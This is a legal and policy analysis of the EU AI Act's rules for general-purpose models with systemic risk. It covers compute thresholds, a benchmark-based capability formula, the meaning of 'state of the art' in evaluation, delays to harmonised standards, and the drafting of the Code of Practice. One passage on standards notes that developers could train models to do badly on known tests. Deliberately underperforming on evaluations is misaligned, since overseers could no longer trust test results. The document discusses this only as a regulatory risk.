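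One test cannot easily satisfy all of this. A broad exam in many subjects may predict general ability well without revealing much about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. A hacking test reveals more about that risk but predicts general ability less well.

The most concrete proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and this paper is one of the pool's six studies. The studies give the experts' opinions, not the Commission's.

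Hobbhahn and his co-authors collected the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5: the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval: short programming tasks

They then applied principal components analysis, the technique described in the previous section. One component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, and they treat it as a measure of general capability. To rate a model, they multiply each of its scores, written as a fraction of 1, by a weight, add up the results and subtract 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculation runs as follows:

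| Benchmark | GPT-4o's score | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

The results add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o's rating is 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses this rating as an illustrative cut-off. Eight of the other 32 models scored higher and would count as having high-impact capabilities.

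The formula only ranks models. The cut-off depends on the choice of reference model, which the study leaves to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. GPT-4o was a placeholder as of February 2025, and the study suggests OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic choices by July 2025. With either one as the reference, some of the eight models would have fallen below the cut-off.

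Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the ranking's robustness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to the scores. The new order still agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall's tau of 0.91, where 1 means identical). Dropping any one benchmark had about the same effect. But a ranking that is stable overall can still be unreliable at the cut-off, the only place where it has legal consequences. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone would have put it above the cut-off.

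The result for DeepSeek-R1 is more worrying. It was among the strongest models in the sample, yet it scored −2.66, third from last and behind a small Llama 2 model from 2023. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The study discloses this as a known failure and calls the exercise a proof of concept. But if a provider had submitted such a result, a leading model would have been left out of the category because of a badly configured test.

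The proposed remedy is for the regulator to prescribe the procedure in detail, including the prompting style, the number of runs and the tools for agentic tasks. If the regulator gets much better results with the method the provider claims to have used, the regulator's figure should count. To save money, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests.

The proposal does fairly well against recital 111 on capability and reasonably well on generality. It provides little evidence of systemic risk, because none of its four tests covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The study expressly leaves open whether the method is suitable for classification under Article 51. It recommends a new set of benchmarks and cut-offs every six months, because benchmarks quickly become outdated. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that the study had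 suggested adding, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

### Could a benchmark replace compute?

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must explicitly define the scope of the Commission's power to do so. Essential elements are reserved for Parliament and the Council. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that essential elements include rules that require political choices between conflicting interests.

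The essential element of the systemic-risk category is surely that extra duties fall on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence of those capabilities. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and refers to an "initial threshold", which suggests that the legislature didn't regard the measure as a fundamental choice. A benchmark that identified frontier models better would serve the same purpose, so Article 290 probably permits adding one by delegated act.

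The wording of Article 51(3) is a bigger obstacle. In 2016, in a dispute over the EU's infrastructure fund, the Court of Justice distinguished the power to amend a law from the power to supplement it. A power to amend lets the Commission change or delete non-essential parts of the law, while a power to supplement only lets it add detail without changing the existing text. Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" thresholds but only "supplement" benchmarks. The Commission can therefore raise or lower the compute threshold and add a test score, but replacing compute with a test score would be risky. It could argue that amending a threshold includes changing what it measures, but recital 111 suggests otherwise.

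The Commission could more safely get much the same effect by raising the compute threshold to, say, 10^26 FLOP and adding a presumption that any model above a certain benchmark score also has high-impact capabilities. Compute would remain a trigger, and the benchmark would cover strong models trained with less compute. But if the Commission raised the compute threshold so far that no model could reach it, it would in effect be repealing the compute presumption, and the new threshold would hardly "reflect the state of the art".

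The choice of benchmark also matters legally. If the Commission used a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons as the sole trigger, it would replace the legislature's criterion, frontier capability, with dangerousness in one field, which looks like a political choice.

A court can also annul a delegated act because its test method is poor. In 2018, the General Court annulled the Commission's energy-labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson challenged them. The rules required testing with an empty dust container, but the underlying directive concerned energy consumption during use. The court held that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of that directive. A developer or a government could use similar grounds to challenge a benchmark protocol that tested models under conditions that hid what they could do.

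The Commission would also lose most of the early warning it gets from compute forecasts if a model were covered only by its score.

### How high should the compute number be?

In the Joint Research Centre's study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They consider compute best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, but poor for tracking a fixed level of capability, because algorithms keep improving.

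Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranges from 25 to 2,007. That is too wide to be much use for planning, but it does show how overstretched the AI Office would be at the high end, since each model may need a demanding review by scarce specialists.

Actual counts have stayed near the bottom of that range. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives the latest count, above 30, but it is second-hand, citing a news report on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. A month earlier, the same blog had reported only 12 "notable" models, also citing Epoch. The gap is much more likely to come from a difference in what the two figures include than from 18 new models in a month. Both figures rest partly on estimates, because many developers don't disclose their compute.

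In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter say they assumed when writing it that only about 5–15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They accept that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed, but warn of estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. They ask the Commission for a new threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on factors other than compute, and enforcement priorities limited to risks specific to the frontier.

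Thirty models don't necessarily contradict that assumption, since the chairs counted providers, and a large developer may have several models above the threshold. The chairs are more concerned about the next companies to cross it, because one with a single middling model and a small safety team would face commitments designed for OpenAI or Google.

According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. MLex also reported that Yoshua Bengio, who takes AI risk seriously, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebuttal.

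The opposing worry is that a higher threshold would miss efficient models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists better efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that if developers kept reusing old base models and improved them with further training that used little compute, compute would stop predicting capability and the threshold would be useless. They saw no sign of this when they wrote.

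Two models in Hobbhahn's table show how far compute and capability can diverge. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the threshold, and scored 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83. Its developer reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13)), below even the current threshold. The scores come from a rough demonstration, but if they are close to right, any compute threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also include the weaker Llama.

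So the objection about efficient models is mainly to compute as a measure, and keeping the threshold at 10^25 wouldn't resolve it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes the related complaint that one-dimensional thresholds depart from technological neutrality. Yet few people want to drop compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, supports compute as an imperfect measure for now. It asks for a capability-based alternative only as an option, because benchmarks change too often and lack a standard method.

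However, the Commission already never hears about some capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would extend that problem to models between the two levels.

On balance, the case for raising the compute threshold is stronger than the case against, because the Act targets the capabilities of the most advanced models, and those capabilities have grown. The case is much stronger if the Commission also adds a capability test, so that providers still have to notify it of strong models that need less compute.

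A single increase wouldn't last long either. Erben and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and a new threshold of 10^26 would by then be about as outdated as 10^25 was when the Commission replaced it. They suggest reviews twice a year, but the objection period alone takes three to six months under Article 97, so one change might take effect just as the next review began. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would avoid repeated delegated acts, but companies couldn't plan around it, and a leading developer could move the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run.

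### No delegated act so far

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported that France had asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission made no change by that date, but then arranged to brief the Member States on 18 September, at the AI Board's meeting, about its plan to update the threshold. MLex reported that the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules.

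In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed systemic-risk criteria, probably those in Annex XIII, as a lower priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models might soon exceed it.

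Parliament and the Council also left the threshold unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51.

No delegated act on the threshold, benchmarks or Annex XIII appears to have been proposed or adopted since. The AI Office therefore began enforcement in August 2026 with the original threshold and no official benchmark for high-impact capabilities. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in the last three months of 2026, it would be unlikely to apply before 2027, because that would require both Parliament and the Council to waive the rest of their time to object.

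## The duty to evaluate and the standards that do not yet exist

Once a model falls into the systemic-risk category, Article 55(1)(a) requires its provider to evaluate it. The duty is a single clause, and most of its phrases leave something for someone to decide.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The provider must "perform model evaluation". The Act doesn't define the term, and the Code's Safety and Security Chapter, drafted by experts, barely narrows it. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk at any stage, with examples ranging from question sets to studies of how much a model helps human users. Article 55 sets no minimum number of tests and no date for them, though recital 114 calls for evaluation "in particular" before the model first goes on the market.

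The evaluation has to follow "standardised protocols and tools". A protocol is the set of instructions for a test, such as which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. The tools are the software that runs and scores the test. The Act has a separate, defined term for official standards, "harmonised standard", so "standardised" probably doesn't mean "laid down in an official standard" here. If it did, no provider could have complied since August 2025, because no such standard exists.

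Annex XI is a better guide. It requires providers to document evaluation results based on "available public evaluation protocols and tools" or on other methodologies. A protocol is therefore probably standardised enough if others can obtain it and repeat the test, and a provider may use its own method if it describes the method properly.

The protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art", which conflicts with the requirement that they be standardised. A method becomes standard after many people have used it, found its faults and agreed on how to fix them, and the newest methods haven't gone through that process. The conflict is sharp in AI because benchmarks become outdated quickly, often by the time they are widely used.

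Grammatically, "reflecting the state of the art" qualifies the protocols and tools, so a provider that follows a widely shared but outdated protocol doesn't fulfil the duty. It is less clear whether an advanced method that only one laboratory uses would fulfil it. One practical way to keep evaluations both standardised and state of the art is to fix the tasks and scoring but update the elicitation. Results then remain roughly comparable between models, and the elicitation keeps up with what attackers could do.

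Adversarial testing is the only evaluation method that Article 55 names. The provider must both conduct and document it, and its purpose must be to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so the Act alone doesn't oblige a provider to bring in outside testers.

### What "state of the art" could mean

The Act uses the expression in several places without defining it. Three readings are plausible, and each gives the decision to different people.

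| Reading | What the provider must match | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Industry practice | The tests that leading developers run | The developers themselves |
| Published science | The best-supported methods in accessible research | Researchers, with the Commission judging which findings count |
| Technical limit | The most revealing test that anyone could run with existing technology | The Commission, if it has testers good enough to know |

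Other EU rules give some support to the industry-practice reading. The law on medical devices refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for such devices, explains this as accepted good practice, not necessarily the most advanced solution. The AI Act uses similar words for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's request for standards on those systems repeats them, citing Article 8.

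Article 55(1)(a) leaves out "generally acknowledged" before "state of the art". The omission looks deliberate beside Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, which refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, technical feasibility and cost. The EU's data protection law also requires companies to weigh the state of the art against the cost of implementation. Article 55(1)(a) has none of these qualifications, which suggests a higher standard than common practice. However, the legislators wrote Chapter V in a hurry, so a court might not put much weight on two missing words. The general principle of proportionality would also still stop the Commission from demanding tests regardless of cost.

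A 1997 judgment on defective products supports the published-science reading. EU law then excused a producer if the "state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow the defect to be discovered. The Court of Justice held that this meant the most advanced knowledge accessible, not the industry's practices and safety standards. The Court's Advocate General contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with research by an academic in Manchuria published only in a local Chinese-language journal. A producer could fairly plead ignorance of the second. Under the Court's test, an industry couldn't lower the standard by ignoring accessible research. Article 55 is worded differently but raises much the same problem.

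The closest precedent for the technical limit is the 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, which compared the wording that statutes use to set technical requirements. The court said that officials need only find out what most practitioners think when a statute refers to generally accepted rules, but when it refers to the state of the art, they have to enter the experts' dispute and work out for themselves what is technically necessary and suitable. The decision would not bind an EU court, but it describes well what the AI Office would have to do and how much expertise it would need.

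The Code's glossary rejects the reading of "state of the art" as industry practice. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". *Global AI Governance Overview*, a guide for companies by Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), instead explains the Code's "state-of-the-art" as both the most advanced stage of a technology and "current best practices". A compliance officer who relied on "current best practices" would aim below the state of the art as the Code defines it.

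The glossary applies only to companies that choose to follow the Code, and it doesn't bind the Court of Justice on the meaning of Article 55. Even so, published science seems the best standard to read into the statute. A standard based on industry practice would let the regulated companies set their own rules, and one based on the limit of what is technically possible would punish a provider for missing a technique that nobody had described. Providers and regulators can both consult published research, so each can hold the other to it.

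Developers would still make some decisions even then. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that safety testing involves deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop, and objects that nobody compels providers to disclose these choices as decisions. That objection is too strong for signatories, which must keep track of key decisions and justify their choice of methods to the AI Office on request, but the public won't necessarily see any of this.

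### An example: the test that all the rivals use

Suppose five leading developers measure hacking ability with the same 100 tasks and let a model work on each task for up to an hour. One of them runs the test on a new model, which solves 22 tasks. The company's own framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 40, so it releases the model without them. Four months earlier, a university team had published a study, with its code, in which older models solved about twice as many of these tasks when they had eight hours and a debugging tool.

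If the state of the art is industry practice, the company has complied. In that case, the five developers set the standard by all using the one-hour limit, perhaps without ever discussing it. None of them has much reason to change first, because a longer test would make its model look more dangerous and could trigger expensive safeguards.

If the state of the art is the best published science, the company is probably in breach, since a doubled score would be 44. It could object that nobody has replicated the study, or that an effect found in older models may not hold for its own. Both objections are reasonable, but four months was long enough for the company to check them by rerunning the tasks with the published code. If the study had come out a week before the release, a breach would be much harder to establish.

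If "state of the art" means the limit of what is technically possible, the company might have been in breach even without the study, because its engineers could have thought of a longer run themselves. The Commission might also ask why they didn't fine-tune the model for hacking or let it work for a week, and the company could not know in advance how much testing would be enough.

A signatory would struggle to defend the one-hour test, because a test that all its rivals use is only best practice, and the Code sets a higher standard. The Code's preamble makes an exception for a less advanced method that can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A model that solved 3 of 100 tasks might qualify for this exception, since doubling its score gives only 6, but a model that solved 22 would not.

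The company's best argument rests on the word "standardised". Its rivals use the one-hour protocol, and one university team uses the eight-hour version. But the study came with code that anyone can run, and "standardised" can sensibly require little more than that while no official standard exists.

### How a provider shows that it has complied

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Complying with such a standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which helps it more than following a code does because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

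The Act doesn't explain what makes alternative means adequate. A company outside the Code can't point to the Code's glossary as an agreed definition, so it has to persuade the Commission that its view of the state of the art is right and that its tests reflect it. If they disagree, only the EU courts can overrule the Commission.

Read literally, "until" would end the code's function as soon as any standard appeared, even one that covered only record-keeping. It makes more sense to read the sentence as ending reliance on the code only for the points that the standard covers. "Published" is also ambiguous, because the standards bodies publish a standard first and the Commission may publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal months later. The presumption begins only when the reference is published. If the code stopped counting on the earlier date, providers would have neither the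 code nor the presumption in between. The Commission could clarify both points in guidelines.

### From a request to a standard

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission, which must first consult the AI Board and stakeholders. Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must issue requests "without undue delay" for all the requirements on high-risk systems. For the duties of model providers, the article adds "as applicable". That wording lets the Commission wait and would make it hard for a government or a company to sue over the delay.

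The request specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover. It goes to one or more of the three European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which may decline it. For AI, CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee called JTC 21. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the standard. *Standard Setting*, a guide on the unofficial AI Act website, describes two steps after drafting. The national bodies first collect comments in an enquiry, and a formal vote follows.

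After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act and cites it in the Official Journal only if it does. The Commission therefore controls the beginning and end of the process, while the experts and national bodies control the content. For model evaluation, the committee would decide, for example, how many attempts a test needs, and the Commission could only accept or refuse the result. The Court of Justice can interpret a standard once the Commission has cited it, because the Court held in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law.

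If standardisation fails, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", by implementing act. A provider that follows them also has a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

But Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard. The standards bodies must then have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and there must be no suitable standard expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications differ from the "common rules" that the Commission could have imposed under Article 56 if the Code had failed.

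The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission proposed changes to the procedure in October 2026, including clearer deadlines and clearer rules on when common specifications are available. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, and allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. Model evaluation is an obvious candidate for these last two changes, since much of the expertise is in testing organisations and government institutes. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, which aims only to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

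### The position in December 2026

The European Commission doesn't appear to have requested a standard for the duties in Article 55. Its existing request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. In a draft of that request, the Commission tied the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which don't apply to models themselves. Some of the resulting standards may contain useful ideas about testing, but a developer that followed them would not be presumed to comply with Article 55.

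The delay is at least partly the Commission's choice. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try the Code first and start on standards after feedback from its use. Bertuzzi wrote that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. No later request for standards seems to have become public.

The delays to the standards for high-risk systems make that date believable. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission sent its AI request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023. By October 2025 the work was so late that the two organisations adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards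 available in the last quarter of 2026.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN-CENELEC adopted one standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, almost 38 months after the Commission requested it. The standard covers how a company organises compliance, not how to test a model. If the Commission requested a standard on model evaluation in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would arrive in March 2030, and the Commission would then review it.

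ISO and IEC, the two global standards bodies, do not appear to have a standard for evaluating the most capable models for systemic risk. Their joint committee on AI has projects that include a series on testing, with a part on red-teaming. If such a standard existed, CEN could adopt it as a European standard, but it would give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission had cited it.

The Commission prefers to build on international standards but doesn't accept them automatically. It judged that ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation, was a poor match for the Act's aims, and asked for a new European standard instead. Under the Code's preamble, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions.

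### Should a standard fix the methods now?

A standard would give companies predictability. At present, a provider can evaluate its model carefully, report the results honestly and still learn afterwards that the Commission had a different view of the state of the art. Smaller developers suffer most because they can't afford to run every plausible test as a precaution. The AI Office would benefit too. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and these covered independent external evaluations among other things. It has no official standard for judging the answers. Common protocols would also let it compare results across companies, which is barely possible when each company chooses its own time limits and tools.

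The main objection is that evaluation is still too immature. Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter about the delays to the high-risk standards, complains that the regulator is asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". He also notes that JTC 21 is among the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which slows consensus. Both problems would be worse for frontier models. The European Commission is itself still looking for advice. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

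A bad standard could also be worse than none, because of the presumption of conformity. Suppose a harmonised standard had prescribed the one-hour limit in the hacking example. The company with 22 solved tasks would then count as compliant, even though a published study gave good reason to think its model could solve 44. The Commission would have to prove the opposite, or withdraw the reference to the standard and wait for a revision. Committees that work by consensus tend to settle on what most members already do, so a standard would probably end up close to industry practice, the least demanding of the three readings. If developers knew the exact test years ahead, they could also train their models to do badly on it, or at least stop looking for dangers it missed.

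Relying on standards bodies also raises a question of legitimacy. The European Ombudsman observes that their work on high-risk systems requires "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the bodies writing the AI standards work transparently, inclusively and accountably (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A standard on model evaluation would involve the same kind of choice if it fixed the score at which a model became too dangerous to release, and her concern would be more serious if outsiders could hardly follow the committee that set it.

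The objections to fixing particular tests, time limits or scores are strong, but they are much weaker when applied to a standard on how to conduct and report an evaluation. Rules about sample sizes, statistical uncertainty, logs and the description of elicitation wouldn't become outdated with each new model. In the hacking example, such a standard would have required the company to disclose the one-hour limit, which would have let the AI Office spot the problem straight away.

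A company that followed such a narrow standard would be presumed only to have reported its test properly, and would still have to defend its choice of test. Because standards take so long to develop, the Commission has good reason to request this one now and leave the choice of tests to instruments that it can revise more quickly.

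## How the Code of Practice was written and given legal effect

Until a harmonised standard exists, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves in its place. Thirteen outside experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025. Its legal basis, Article 56 of the Act, lists topics and sets a deadline but leaves the drafting procedure almost entirely to the AI Office.

### What Article 56 asks for

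The idea of a code of practice probably came from the November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation". That phrase is close to a contradiction, and the Act keeps some of the tension. Providers can choose not to sign a code, but those that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Under Article 56, a code should cover at least the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55. For the most capable models, this includes the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for assessing and managing that risk. Article 56 doesn't mention model evaluation by name, so a code covers it only as part of risk assessment and through Article 55. A code should also state its objectives, contain commitments with key performance indicators "as appropriate", and have its signatories report regularly to the AI Office.

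The article allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process". In practice, the roles were roughly the reverse of what this wording suggests, with experts writing the code and providers advising.

### Four versions in eight months

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025, nine months after it entered into force. The AI Office invited participants and opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024, before the Act was in force. The consultation received 427 submissions and closed on 18 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September.

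The AI Office shaped work on the Code from the start through its questionnaire. The questionnaire gave respondents a template that followed the structure of the planned working groups, and their answers were to form the basis of the first draft. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, published the questionnaire along with its response.

One of the four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with models with systemic risk, with one group each for assessing the risks, reducing them by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to do both. Evaluation was mainly the risk assessment group's responsibility.

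| Version | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and key performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments, 10 of them in the Safety and Security Chapter |

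Participants commented on each draft in writing and at meetings, and again between the third draft and the final text. The experts had only five weeks to review the comments on the first draft and publish a second, which was almost twice as long.

Even so, the experts finished the Code more than two months late, 23 days before the duties began to apply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that over 1,000 stakeholders contributed and that the Commission "received" the Code from the experts, wording that puts some distance between the Commission and the experts.

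### Who had influence over the text

The AI Office had more influence than its formal role of facilitator suggests. It designed the process, decided who was eligible to take part, chose the experts who chaired the working groups and gave them legal advice throughout. In the second draft, it inserted a box suggesting that the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in its own guidelines rather than the Code. It also took one topic away from the experts by writing the template for the summary of training content itself, although Article 56 lists the level of detail in that summary as a matter for a code. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it has signed the Code.

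The 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence and did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and a majority worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Britain and Canada. Unlike experts on a standards committee, the chairs did not have to reach consensus. They could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and in some cases did. They also did not always write what the Commission would have liked.

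Nine of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security Chapter, including Matthias Samwald, who chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio now also sits on the Scientific Panel, so he may have to consider an alert about a model whose developer tested it under rules he helped write.

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs as a group only at four plenary sessions, where few of them could speak, although the chairs could meet separately with anyone who asked. There are decent arguments for giving providers more access. Article 56 gives them the leading role, only they can sign the Code, and they know best what their models can do. But they also have the most to gain from undemanding rules.

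The AI companies' strongest leverage was probably their ability to refuse to sign the code. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused, it would have embarrassed the Commission, and everyone involved knew it. The Commission also had leverage, because it could have imposed its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by August 2025.

The Member States, whose governments had the original idea, contributed little. The AI Board and its steering group on general-purpose models only started work at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and the national authorities weren't operational. The European Parliament had more opportunity to contribute. Although Article 56 doesn't mention Parliament, the chairs and the AI Office consulted its working group on the Act in every round.

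### Evaluation rules that changed between drafts

The second draft attached key performance indicators to its measures, but the final text has none. An indicator for evaluations might have been a minimum number of attempts per task, which an official could check against a report. Without such figures, the AI Office has to judge from the provider's description whether the testing was thorough enough. The Commission noticed the gap but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary of the Commission's formal opinion on the Code.

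The law firm Paul, Weiss observed a similar change in the rules on risk frameworks, the documents in which providers set out how they will assess and handle systemic risk. The Code's final version has less detail on what a framework should contain and relies more on general principles.

It is hard to establish who pressed for these cuts. In their introduction to the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed simplification among their main aims, which would explain both cuts. Companies had also asked for a simpler text, so the cuts could be a concession to them. The chairs can't clarify this before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, because they signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting.

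An industry objection may have narrowed the rule on outside testing. The third draft contained a separate commitment to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless the model was sufficiently safe. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, objected that such assessments were burdensome. In the final text, the rule is in an appendix and covers external model evaluations instead of the whole risk assessment, still with exceptions.

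### The dispute over "approved"

The finished Code of Practice had no legal effect of its own. Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code, but the Act did not make clear who approves one.

The original Article 56(6) set out two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and published their assessment. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". This required a vote by the committee of Member States.

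The wording favoured the second procedure, the only one described with the verb "approve". The Commission's questions and answers on the Code seemed to support this reading. On that reading, the Code would have been useless to providers on 2 August 2025, because no implementing act was ready.

The structure of the article favoured the first reading, under which a published assessment already made a code usable. General validity would then be a further and more drastic step, and it would make sense to reserve the heavier procedure for it. EU data protection law works this way: a supervisory authority first approves a code, and the Commission can then give it general validity by decision. The Commission adopted this reading of the article in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. It likewise states in its FAQ that providers may rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board have assessed it as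 adequate.

The Commission and the Board published separate positive assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited the Code's provisions on red-teaming, adversarial testing and simulations in its opinion. It also noted that evaluations must be reproducible and transparent, and must inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

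The assessment took three weeks, which is very little time to examine a text of this length from scratch. But the AI Office had advised the chairs on every draft, so it must have known long before July whether it could accept the result. Although the assessment was independent of the providers, it was hardly independent of the drafting.

### Why adherence helps without proving anything

A provider that signs and follows the Code can cite this as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission may still disagree. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and does not provide legal certainty.

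Suppose a signatory tests its model for hacking ability in the way it thinks the Code requires, and the AI Office later gets much higher scores from the same model. The Commission would weigh both the company's adherence to the Code and the higher scores as evidence, because following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would. The EU courts could review the Commission's decision.

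The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an infringement. But a signatory that ignored the Code's rules on evaluation would have trouble explaining how it still met Article 55.

The more tangible benefits of signing come from how the European Commission treats signatories. It intends to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, and it promises them "increased trust". Non-signatories have to report their alternative measures and may receive more requests for information. The Commission may also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

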